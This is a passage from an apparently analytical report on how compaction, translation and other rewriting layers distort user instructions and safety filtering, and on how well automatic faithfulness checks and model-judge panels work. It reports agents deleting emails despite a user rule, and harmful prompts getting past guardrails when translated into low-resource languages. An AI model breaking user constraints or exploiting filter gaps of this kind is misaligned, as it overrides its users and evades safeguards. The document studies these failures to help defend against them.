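| gpt-oss-120b, free to act | 27.8% | 73.4% | 31.8% | 99.7% |

The first three rows support the idea that long histories are a large part of the problem. Even with the rule still in the full history, gpt-oss-120b complied only 65.1% of the time, and compaction lowered that by less than seven percentage points. The two smaller models almost never followed a rule at the start of a long history, but compaction improved their compliance, presumably because the few rules that were kept were easier to find in a short summary.

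The last row shows the opposite result. When gpt-oss-120b was free to act, it usually obeyed a rule in the full history, but after compaction it acted almost as if the rule had never existed. Part of the difference between the two tests comes from the choice of rules. With the same six rules but only two options, compliance fell from 66.0% to 49.3%, a drop of 17 points, compared with 42 when the model was free to act. The test that left the model free to act is closer to what agents do, so it probably deserves more weight.

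Chen separated the effect of losing a rule from the effect of a long history more cleanly, but only for GLM-5.1 and a history of 5,900 tokens. The model never broke the rule when it had the full history. It broke the rule 60% of the time when it had a summary that left the rule out, and never when the rule was put back into the same summary. Deleting a rule is therefore enough to cause violations. Length could still have a separate effect in histories twenty times as long, and ConPact suggests that it does.

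A bigger context window would delay compaction, which can drop the user's rules, but it would also make those rules easier to overlook among more text. Restating the rules near the end of the context helps with both problems.

### Keeping the rules outside the summary

Wang and colleagues automated this with an extractor that keeps the user's rules in a separate list. After each user message, a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, looks for instructions that should continue to apply. Its input also includes the assistant's previous message, so that it can interpret a phrase like "do that going forward", and the existing list, so that it doesn't add duplicates. For each new rule, it writes a one-sentence version and quotes the words that support it. The software appends the list to every summary, and the summariser cannot shorten it.

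The extractor captured 90.3% to 95.1% of the inserted rules, depending on the kind of history. With the list added, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93.4% and 96.3%. Processing all the user messages in a 100,000-token history took at most 13 seconds on average, spread over the whole conversation.

The extractor's instructions are to keep a rule only if it would clearly still apply to an unrelated question several turns later, and to discard instructions for the current task. The inserted rules fit these criteria because they began with "For the rest of this session". Yue's condition concerned one job in one inbox, so the extractor might have discarded it. The extractor also only adds rules. If a user says "go ahead and delete them", the old ban stays on the list, and the main model has to infer that it no longer applies.

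A one-sentence version of a user's condition is itself a rewrite, and it could turn "don't delete anything until I confirm" into "confirm before deleting important emails". A list of conditions would be safer if it included the user's exact words. Chen's method, *constraint pinning*, does this by restoring the original rule after every compaction. In Chen's main tests, it reduced the violation rate to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. In a separate test with three models, agents with pinned rules still completed 99% of the actions that the rules allowed.

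Deployers can also put lasting rules where compaction won't remove them. Chen found that violations rose by 50 points when the rule was an ordinary user instruction, but didn't rise when it was in a system message that the software preserved. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenClaw's memory file also survives compaction. Both work only for rules that someone stores there, and users who add a condition in the middle of a chat may not know they need to store it.

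Amazon's service lets a deployer pause the agent after it writes the summary. The deployer could use the pause to show the user the list of rules and ask whether anything is missing. Reading a short list takes much less time than checking a whole summary, and the user would easily notice if "ask me before deleting" were missing.

An agent may break even a rule that survives word for word, as it did in the 13 inbox sessions where it deleted emails despite the reminder. The delete tool in that test needed no separate approval. Requiring the user to press a button would have prevented all those deletions, whatever the summary contained. The deployer has to build such a check in advance, so it can protect an inbox but can't enforce a condition that nobody foresaw, such as "don't mention the merger to Dana".

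## How translation before the model or its safety filter changes meaning

A translator replaces every word of a message, so it can change the meaning of even a one-line request. Deployers use translators as cleanup layers in two ways. In a translate-first design, the layer translates the request into English, the main model answers the English version, and a second translation usually puts the answer back into the user's language. In a filter-only design, the safety filter checks an English translation, but the main model receives the user's original words.

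### One sentence in both designs

Suppose a user asks a pharmacy's AI assistant in Spanish, "¿Cuántas pastillas le doy para que se duerma?" This means "How many pills do I give" someone or something to bring on sleep. "Le" can mean him, her, it or a polite "you", so the translator has to pick an English word. Earlier messages might show which is right, but a translator that handles one message at a time doesn't have access to them.

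If the translator writes "How many pills should I give her to knock her out?", an English filter will probably block the request in either design. Blocking it is a mistake if the user has been describing a nervous dog that the vet wants sedated for a flight.

If the translator writes "How many pills should I give it to help it sleep?", the filter will probably classify this as a question about a pet and let it through, even if the user plans to drug a date. In the translate-first design, the main model also receives what looks like a question about a pet, so its answer may be of little use for the crime. In the filter-only design, the main model receives the Spanish and the earlier messages, and may correctly identify what the user wants. The filter has approved a sentence that the main model never received, so only the main model's own training to refuse can prevent a harmful answer.

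Honest users are better off when the system translates requests only for the safety filter, because the main model still receives the original text of any request that passes. If the system translates every request before the main model sees it, all users get answers based on the translation.

### Translating for the main model

Translating input into English first made sense when language models were trained mostly on English text. In *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?*, a 2023 paper, models translated test questions into English and then answered their own translations. They consistently did better this way than when they answered the original questions. Evidently, they could translate the other languages but couldn't use their full ability when working in them.

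In *Breaking the Language Barrier*, Intrator, Halfon and colleagues (2024) challenged the practice of translating input into English first. They tested PaLM 2, a Google model trained on many languages, by comparing its answers to the original text and to an English translation across 108 languages and six benchmarks. The larger version of PaLM 2 did better without translation in 94 languages. On a reading test in 104 languages, it averaged 88.4% on the original text and 84.3% on the translation. Translation was consistently better in only seven languages: Bambara, Cusco-Collao Quechua, Lingala, Oromo, Punjabi, Tigrinya and Tsonga.

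Intrator and colleagues also warned that averages can mislead. In earlier results for GPT-4, translation had the higher average accuracy, yet most languages did better without it. A more recent comparison, *No One Fits All* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), has the same problem. It gave DeepSeek-V3.1 exam questions in ten languages, and the table shows the model's accuracy in eight of them.

| Language | Original question | English translation |
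|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Spanish | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| German | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| Sinhala | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% |
| Korean | 36.1% | 84.8% |

Translation raised the ten-language average from 72.5% to 81.7%, but Korean accounts for more than half of the gain. Wu and colleagues suggest the model had seen too little Korean in training, but a fault in the test seems more likely, because the model scored 77.6% when prompted in Korean another way. Without Korean, the average gain is 4.9 points, and most of it comes from Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba.

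These exam questions were originally in English, so a translator may recover the wording that the model saw in training. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, avoided this problem by using requests that native speakers had written in Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. Three current models had to choose the user's intent from a list. Translating the requests first raised accuracy from 84% to 89% for OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, from 70% to 92% for a Microsoft model and from 81% to 91% for one from Perplexity. So translation still helps with short, practical requests in these languages.

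Translating prompts into English works less well when the answer depends on local culture. In *CulturALL* (2026), a test of culturally grounded tasks, accuracy was 36.4% on English translations, about eight percentage points lower than on the original prompts. The researchers suspect that the original language carries cultural context that translation loses.

Even where translating input into English helps, models still do worse than on material originally in English. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) found that translating Romanian claims into English raised a Llama model's accuracy from 17.9% to 50.5%, but the same model scored 80% on English material. The paper attributes part of the remaining gap to oversimplification and lost context. Newer models also perform worse in languages other than English. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension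 Gap* (2026), which tested how well models understand evidence in 16 languages, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.489 in English and on average 0.101 lower in the others. GPT-5.6 Terra's average drop was 0.062.

A deployer can translate some messages, or parts of them, and leave the rest in the original language. *Beyond English* (2025) found that translating only selected parts of a prompt worked better than translating all of it or none. In *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim (2026) trained small Qwen models to call a translator only when they needed one. For each training question, the model made four attempts with a translation and four without. Translation counted as useful if it produced at least two more correct answers. The model received a small reward for calling the translator on those questions and a small penalty for calling it on others.

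The smaller model's average accuracy was 8.4 points higher after training with a translator than after similar training without one. It rarely called the translator for questions in English or Chinese but often did for Yoruba and Zulu, neither of which was in its training questions. By contrast, a detector from *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) called the translator for 63.5% of the hardest problems in English, apparently because it misclassified difficult mathematics as a language problem.

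Kang and Kim also looked at how untrained models responded to questions they misunderstood. The models' reasoning often expressed doubt about what the question meant, but their answers were confident and didn't mention the doubt. If a model calls a translator at that point, the call adds the English version to its context without removing the original. The model can then still use a detail that the translator dropped, which it can't do when a translate-first layer gives it only the translation.

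### Translating only for the filter

Filters have had the same bias towards English. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that Meta's Llama Guard 3 caught 58% of the unsafe prompts in one multilingual collection and 29% in another. About 95% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe, so its main fault was missing harm. Attackers can exploit this kind of weakness. In a 2023 experiment by Yong, Menghini and Bach, under 1% of harmful English prompts got past a widely used model's safeguards, but 79% did when translated into languages with little training data.

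Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026), in *Unseen Harm*, tested how translating Urdu posts into English changes a filter's decisions. Five language models labelled about 4,500 posts as hateful, offensive or normal, first in the original and then in English. Between 15.9% and 31.6% of the labels changed, depending on the model. Between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts were labelled normal in the original but hateful or offensive in English.

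Kara-Isitt and colleagues treat those posts as harm that the models missed in Urdu. Some could instead be harmless posts that sounded worse in translation, since the measure compares the two labels with each other and not with a human's. The results also depended on the translator. On a sample of 125 posts, three of the models changed 12% to 15% of their labels when Google Translate supplied the English and 19% to 25% when an open model called NLLB did. A deployer who switches to a cheaper translator may therefore change what the filter blocks, even if the filter stays the same.

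Running the filter on both the original message and its translation, and blocking the message if either looks harmful, would catch more but would also produce the false alarms of both checks. Yao and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in their main experiment, which covered 51 languages. A program acted on gpt-6-luna's reading of a request only if the model was at least 90% confident, and otherwise passed the request to a person. It handled 59% of English requests and 36% of Swahili ones. After translation, it handled 58% of the Swahili requests, but the error rate among those it handled rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. For every hundred Swahili requests, correct automatic decisions rose from about 34 to 54 and wrong ones from about two to four. The task was sorting everyday requests, so the gain might be larger or smaller for a safety filter.

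### Why guardrails weaken in other languages

A model might comply with a harmful request in Swahili because it is less safe in Swahili generally, or because that particular request came through the translation badly. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tried to separate these causes. They sent 315 prompts in ten languages to 61 configurations of commercial models and collected 1.9 million responses. Their method comes from exam design, where statisticians separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty. For model *j*, prompt *i* and language *L*, the probability of a safe response is

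$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The model's general safety is θ, and δ adjusts it for the language. Three difficulty terms offset these. The first, β, is how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English, γ is the difficulty that the language adds to every prompt, and τ is the remaining difficulty specific to one prompt in one language. A mistranslation should show up in τ. The factor α is how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

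Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but bad translations did matter in extreme cases. One translation changed a prompt about how to "hot-wire a car" into a question about how to "warm a car", and another changed "roofie a drink" (drug it) into stealing a drink. A model that answers such a prompt may look unsafe when it has only answered a harmless question. Among prompts with perfect translations but very high τ, native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of 30, such as a reference to an American institution.

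The 1% figure may be too low for a live product. The translations were fairly good, and native speakers found notable problems in 11% of the 945 they rated. A cheap translator working on casual Yoruba would probably do worse. The translations were also from English into other languages, while a cleanup layer translates other languages into English.

Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, including all 16 versions of Grok. On average, the Grok versions gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Failure to understand the prompts explained little of this difference. Translating a Bengali attack into English before such a model answers could make the attack more likely to succeed.

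### Guards that read the original language

A guard that works in the user's language needs no translator when it runs, but its developers usually need one to make the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents an open guard for 46 languages, reports that an early version trained on English missed far more harmful prompts in other languages. To fix this, the developers added translated harmful prompts to the training data, but no translated harmless ones. As a result, the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence.

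The developers fixed this by translating harmful and harmless prompts in pairs that share a topic and its alarming vocabulary but differ in intent. For example, one prompt might ask how to make chlorine gas and the other might ask about its history as a weapon. Because both kinds of prompt appear in every language, neither the script nor the vocabulary indicates whether a prompt is harmful.

Translators also tended to turn slang and curt messages into polite, standard prose, which could teach a guard to judge tone instead of intent. To prevent this, the developers had the translator name each message's tone before translating it. One translator refused a prompt in Swahili, and the pipeline stored the refusal as the translation. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes another guard, whose developers consider a change in a prompt's safety label the most serious translation error and look for it by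 translating the text back into English.

Many guards still do poorly in African languages. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested guards in ten of these languages, using scenarios specific to each country. Native speakers checked the labels and translations. Guards were scored by F1, which combines the share of each class that a guard finds with the share of its labels that are right. Nearly half of the guards scored 53.1% or less. Random guessing would score about 50%, since about half of the prompts were harmful. Better guards often had a larger gap between their scores in English and in the African languages, which suggests that translation could help these guards most.

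The main models sometimes failed to help with a harmful request only because their reply was too garbled to be useful. Translating the request into English could remove this accidental protection.

Some harm is hard to recognise in any language because it doesn't depend on particular words. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on messages with similar words but different purposes. One published English pair is "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights." In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at separating harmful from harmless messages. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and romanised Hindi.

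Even a perfect English translation won't give a safety filter the evidence it needs when that evidence lies outside the sentence. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which might come from a predator or from an older sibling planning a surprise present.

### What translators add and leave out

Translation systems both omit and add content, and researchers call an addition a hallucination when the source doesn't support it. Older translation systems often produced obvious hallucinations, such as one word repeated dozens of times. HalOmi, a 2023 dataset, contains naturally occurring examples from those systems.

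Language models make less obvious additions. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, who work for the translation company Language Weaver, sort them into four kinds:

- Oscillatory additions repeat words or symbols.
- Detached additions replace nearly all of the source with something else, such as an apology for not translating it.
- Partially detached additions put extra material around a translation, such as "Certainly! The following translation in Italian can be".
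- Minimally detached additions insert a few plausible words, as when "a view of the sea" becomes "a breathtaking view of the sea" in Italian.

Professional translators found additions in 22 of 197 passages translated from English to Italian (11%). The passages came from a test set for small additions and from 2023 language models, so this rate doesn't describe everyday use of current systems.

In the filter-only design, a translator's refusal could let a harmful message through. If the translator refuses to translate a violent threat, the filter may receive only "I don't feel comfortable translating that", classify it as harmless and pass the original threat to the main model. The software should treat a refusal as a failed translation.

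Small additions are harder to judge because good human translators make them too. Vasileva and Sim give the example of "Al's was around the corner", which a model translated into Italian as "Al's shop was around the corner". Another model expanded "NSW" to "New South Wales". Translators call this *explicitation*, which means stating what is implicit in the source to help the new reader follow it.

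In a third case, the English referred to "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch translation named North Korea. Judged by that sentence alone, the name is an invention, but it would be a fair explanation if the previous paragraph had been about North Korea. Similarly, "Al's shop" is wrong if Al runs a bar. Added words are fair only if the source and its context support them, and a translator that processes one message at a time often lacks the context needed to check.

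This distinction is also hard to draw automatically. Vasileva and Sim matched the words of each translation to the words of its source and flagged any run of two or more unmatched words. On the 197 passages, this caught 17 of the 22 additions but also flagged 59 passages that the translators had not marked. Only three of those were strictly explicitation. Many of the others were flagged because one language needed more words, as when "get" became three words in Italian.

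### Which languages bear the errors

Translation is least reliable in the languages whose speakers gain most from it. Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek answered even poorly translated questions more accurately than the originals. Translation raised its accuracy by 14.2 points on the tenth of questions with the poorest translations, compared with 9.3 points across all questions.

Several studies found more problems in some languages than in others, and Yoruba comes up repeatedly. One translator that HaloGuard's developers tried produced repetitive loops in more than 27% of its Yoruba output. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) also reports poor results for African and South American languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored 91.0 on chains of well-resourced languages but 75.4 on chains of African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored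 43.7. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Javanese and Swahili had the largest shares of prompts with extra safety difficulties. Khmer had the lowest rate of automatic handling after translation in all three of Yao and colleagues' systems.

Showing users the rewritten message works less well for translation than for transcription. A Yoruba speaker who can't read English can't check an English translation, and translating it back for approval can introduce a new error or hide the first one. Giving the main model both the original and the translation doesn't require the user to know English.

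## Whether a rewrite can be checked for faithfulness

A deployer with 100,000 messages a day can't have people compare every rewrite with its original, so most of the checking has to be automatic. Most kinds of automatic check are poor at detecting small edits that reverse a meaning. How much a check can find depends largely on what the rewrite is compared with. A test may include a correct text for comparison, but in live use there is usually only the original message, and some checks use only the rewrite.

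### Checking against a correct text

Word error rate and character error rate both need a *reference*, a text that someone has verified. The organisers of the URGENT speech competition used references to catch an enhancer that sounded excellent but changed the words. Live messages have no reference, so a deployer can use error rates to measure how often a layer fails in tests, but not to identify which live messages it got wrong.

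Checking faithfulness also requires deciding which errors matter. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) gave native speakers a checklist for judging paraphrases. A paraphrase failed if it flipped a negation, reversed a comparison, swapped subject and object, changed a number or name, or turned a "must" into a "may". Differences in style didn't count. A deployer could apply the same checklist to a test set and count each kind of error separately.

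References can be wrong. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the human translations used as references in a yearly translation competition from 2022 to 2024. Depending on the language pair, 19% to 87% of segments in these translations contained errors. In 2024, the best system outscored the human translation in every pair.

Kim and colleagues then deliberately swapped names in the references and rescored the same translations. A translation should score lower against a reference with the wrong names, but it scored higher in 23% and 27% of cases with two of the best learned metrics, and in 98% and 95% with two older metrics, chrF and BERTScore. The chrF result is odd because chrF counts matching characters, yet the average score rose by 43 points. Swapping a few names is unlikely to explain that rise, so the damaged references may have differed from the clean ones in other ways too.

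### Embedding similarity

The cheapest way to compare an original with its rewrite is to turn each into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and measure how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the same direction. The software accepts the rewrite if the score is above a threshold.

In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a similarity check from a working agent system. The check was meant to raise an alarm when a rewrite changed an instruction's meaning. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that did so, and it caught none of them. All 56 scored at least 0.83, well above the alarm threshold of 0.60. One that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. A stricter threshold wouldn't have helped much, because faithful rewrites scored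 between 0.87 and 0.99, which overlaps with the scores of the unfaithful ones.

Reversing an instruction usually takes a word or two, while faithfully rewording it changes most of the words. Embeddings respond strongly to wording and topic, so they can score a reversed instruction as similar to the original. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), three embedding models gave "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" similarity scores between 0.80 and 0.96, and the model specialised in medical text gave the highest. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes this weakness to the usual definition of similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

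Embeddings contain some information about meaning. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared the same number of words with the original, the two best set-ups ranked the paraphrase as closer 79% to 90% of the time. Real rewrites, however, aren't matched for shared words.

Fixed rules can catch some changes in meaning that embedding comparisons miss. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) uses embeddings to merge duplicate facts. In its tests, statements that differed only in a number or a "not" could score above 0.95 for similarity, so it added rules that compare numbers and negations directly. A similar rule for names would make sense, since BERTScore also compares embeddings and did badly with swapped names.

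### Two-way entailment

A stricter method uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and runs it in both directions. The rewrite has probably added something if the original doesn't imply it, and omitted something if it doesn't imply the original. For example, if "Send the draft to Dana, but don't copy legal" is rewritten as "Send the draft to Dana", the original implies the rewrite, but the rewrite doesn't imply the original. A rewrite that substitutes one thing for another usually fails both tests.

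Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 small edits to two Quebec statutes, such as replacing *doit* (must) with *peut* (may). Each edit changed the law's meaning but kept about 93% of the words. Baral compared the drop in each metric's score after an edit with the drop when the two sentences were unrelated. For seven embedding-based metrics, the first drop was only 2% to 4% of the second. For two-way entailment, it was 67%.

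Baral's test had no harmless paraphrases, so a checker that flagged every change would also have done well. Frias included faithful rewrites when testing an entailment model in the agent safeguard. The model ranked faithful rewrites above unfaithful ones 83% of the time on one set of examples, but only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing, on a second set written separately. The second set had only 40 examples, so the true figure is uncertain, but the drop is a good reason to test a checker on material its developers didn't write.

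Entailment scores also fall when two texts differ in length. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) paired short correct answers, such as "Charles Darwin.", with long ones that gave the same fact in a full sentence with extra details. The average entailment score was 0.291. This makes two-way entailment a poor fit for compaction, because no short summary implies the whole history. The deployer would have to stop testing whether the summary implies the history, but that test is the one that detects omissions, such as a missing side constraint.

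### Language-model judges

A language model can also read both texts and judge whether they mean the same. In Baral's test, a DeepSeek model gave identical clauses 10 out of 10, unrelated ones 1.06 and reversed ones 6.69. The reversed clauses scored this high partly because the scoring instructions deducted only one point per error. With a plain instruction, a reversed clause's score fell 69% of the way towards that of an unrelated clause, compared with 42% under a prompt that closely followed the original scoring rules.

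For summaries, *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judges with a human annotator on 492 sentences. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection, and the worst on up to 29%. If a judge has a 10% chance of error on each sentence and the errors are independent, it will misjudge at least one sentence in 65% of ten-sentence summaries.

A judge doesn't have to be large. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to detect unfaithful text, and it outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 tasks. But judges differ in how strict they are. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), GPT-5-mini rejected only 1% to 2% of the paraphrases that GPT-4o-mini had accepted, yet it accepted many that GPT-4o-mini had rejected. Replacing the judge can therefore greatly change the number of false alarms,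 even if the rewriting layer stays the same.

*Quality estimation* means judging a translation without a reference translation to compare it with. Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026), in *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, asked models whether German translations of English sentences contained errors that changed the meaning. They scored the answers with a correlation that is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.95 on a partly synthetic collection, 0.55 on one from 2022 and 0.33 on one from 2021, which contained subtler errors. After fine-tuning on about 170,000 examples, the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.92 on the 2022 collection but only 0.51 on the 2021 one. A high score on synthetic errors is so far weak evidence that a checker will find the errors a translator actually makes.

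### Round-trip translation

Round-trip translation turns the rewrite back into the original language, so that someone who reads only that language can compare the two. *M-GATE* (2026) favours it because it doesn't need a judge competent in the other language. The standard objection, which *M-GATE* also reports, is that a faithful round trip doesn't prove that the first translation was faithful, because the second translator may repair the first one's error.

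Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, measured how often this happens. The material was manuals for farm machinery in 24 languages, with 5,332 planted errors. One version of a small open model translated each passage back into English, and simple rules checked whether the planted error was still visible. Another version read the English and the translation together and reported any difference. Oksanen tested both before and after training on other manuals from the same manufacturer:

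| | Round trip, untrained | Round trip, trained | Direct check, untrained | Direct check, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All planted errors detected | 81% | 65% | 19% | 91% |
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 94% | 30% | 20% | 96% |
| Negation removed | 85% | 66% | 28% | 98% |
| Unit changed | 100% | 88% | 15% | 62% |
| Unmodified text flagged | 24.1% | 17.5% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

Training made the back-translator worse at revealing errors, apparently because it had learned the manuals' usual wording. In the English manual, the tractor "must" be heavier than the machine. When a translation weakened this to "should", the trained model often wrote "must" again, which hid the error. Training also raised the model's score on an automatic measure of translation quality from 80.0 to 84.9, so a deployer who looked only at that score would have chosen the trained model, even though it was more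 dangerous.

The direct checker did much better, but it missed many changed units. A simple rule that compares numbers and units caught those, but it also flagged harmless differences, such as a space in a large number.

Round-trip scores are also hard to compare across different kinds of text. *IndicDBBench* (2026) found that the score depended mostly on how predictable the text was. Round trips are better suited to deciding what people should check first. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), reviewers who checked the 20% of translations from Pali that changed most on the way back would have found 67.1% of the major errors. About 23% of the passages they checked would have contained a major error. The researchers deliberately filled the sample with risky passages, so that share would be lower on ordinary text.

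### Checking the rewrite alone

If the deployer hasn't kept the original, a checker can only ask whether the rewrite looks plausible. *Are These Even Words?* proposed a measure of "gibberishness" for generated speech in October 2025. A language model for speech turns the audio into tokens and calculates how surprising each one is, given those before it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

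Real sentences should get low values and gibberish high ones. Another version of the measure uses a text model, GPT-2, to score a transcript of the speech.

The researchers tested these measures on speech that systems had generated from silent video of people's lips. Ten people transcribed the speech. Their word error rates correlated with the transcript measure at 0.59 and with the best speech model at 0.58. An automatic rating of sound quality correlated at only 0.01, so it was useless for finding wrong words.

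The transcript measure worked better with QuartzNet, an older recogniser, than with the stronger Parakeet, which tends to turn unclear speech into sensible sentences and so keeps GPT-2 from detecting the gibberish. A more basic weakness of plausibility checks is that they measure how well the rewrite fits a language prior, and a cleanup layer's worst errors fit it very well. A mistaken "fifteen milligrams" would pass easily, and a correct but unusual drug name might not. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a similar tool for scanned documents, which marks words that look like reading errors. It would presumably catch "patlent" but miss a real surname that had replaced another.

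Some detectors use signals from the model that wrote the text. In January 2026, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues tested three of them with questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu (*Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*). One reads the model's internal activations, and the other two measure how much the model's answers vary when the same question is repeated. On questions about capitals, the models' accuracy was on average 66% lower in Urdu than in English, but the score of a detector that read activations was only 11% lower. Detection is easier than answering because a detector only has to classify each answer as right or wrong.

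On the capitals questions, one detector scored 35% lower in Urdu than in English when trained only on English, and 14% lower when trained on all five languages. A deployer serving Urdu speakers would therefore need training examples in Urdu. Datta and colleagues tested factual answers, not rewrites, and a rewriting layer that confidently replaces an unusual name with a common one may show no sign of uncertainty.

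Guard models also score a text without seeing the original. *When Meaning Doesn't Matter* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reported that guards often give very different scores to responses that differ in wording but not in meaning. A deployer therefore can't treat a change in the guard's score as evidence that a rewrite changed the meaning. Even a faithful rewrite could change whether the guard blocks a message.

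### Agreement between readers

For speech and scanned pages, a deployer can have two models read the same input separately and send any disagreement to a person. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes such a system for historical documents and explains that if two models make errors independently at rates ε₁ and ε₂, both will be wrong on only ε₁ × ε₂ of the fields. At 5% each, that is 0.25% of fields, and those errors go undetected only when both models make the same mistake.

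Readers with the same language prior don't make errors independently. On the pharmacy call, two recognisers might both transcribe "fifty" as "fifteen". If an enhancer has already turned "fifty" into a clear "fifteen" in the audio they receive, both will almost certainly write the wrong number.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two models checking the same claims. If the models accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is

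$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each have a 10% error rate and their errors are uncorrelated, the chance that both err on the same case is 1%. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 3.7%. Using more diverse models might cut the correlation to 0.2, which would lower the chance to 2.8%, but halving both error rates with the correlation still at 0.3 would lower it to 1.7%.

Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 open models. In tests that read the models' activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another way of reading the activations. In tests that used the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

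In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) give a clear example of shared priors. They generated 781 pictures in which a sign had a misspelt word and the scene suggested the usual spelling, such as "dolphiin" beside a dolphin. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave identical readings for 474 of them. Eighteen of those readings were wrong, and in 16 of these the models had written the usual spelling. If the models had made errors independently at their separate error rates, all three would have been wrong on only about four pictures.

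Agreement still helped. The error rate was 3.8% where the three models agreed, compared with 11.7% for the best of them on all the pictures. Adding a fourth model, Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking, raised the error rate among the accepted readings to 5.8%, because it agreed with all 18 wrong readings and disagreed with 165 correct ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a larger panel adds. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 entailment questions, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.391. The number of independent votes this is worth is

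$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

When all nine panel members agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their votes had been independent. People also disagree on many of the questions, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. Still, the panel did hardly better than its best member.

The problem of shared errors may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same for more accurate models and for models from the same developer. Using a different kind of model as the judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with models built only to choose among fixed answers, and found that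 both tended to be wrong on the same cases.

For scanned pages, a traditional text recogniser is probably the most useful second system for checking a vision-language model's output, because the two make different kinds of mistakes. Their outputs will also differ often on poor print, so people will have more pages to check.

### False alarms and audits

Even an accurate checker raises mostly false alarms when altered messages are rare. Suppose a layer alters 1% of 100,000 messages, and a checker catches 90% of the altered ones but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones:

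| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Faithful | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags (15.4%) mark real errors. Reviewers would read six or seven flagged messages for each error they found, and might start to approve them without much thought. If the layer altered only 0.1% of messages, fewer than 2% of flags would mark real errors.

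These assumptions are realistic. Oksanen's trained checker detected 91% of planted errors and flagged 3.4% of unmodified text. When Oksanen examined flagged passages in real Finnish translations, most were false alarms. The checker in the example is still useful, because the messages it passes have an error rate of about 0.11% instead of 1%.

To find out how often a layer really changes the meaning, a deployer needs an audit, in which people compare a random sample of rewrites with the originals. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 messages would be

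$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

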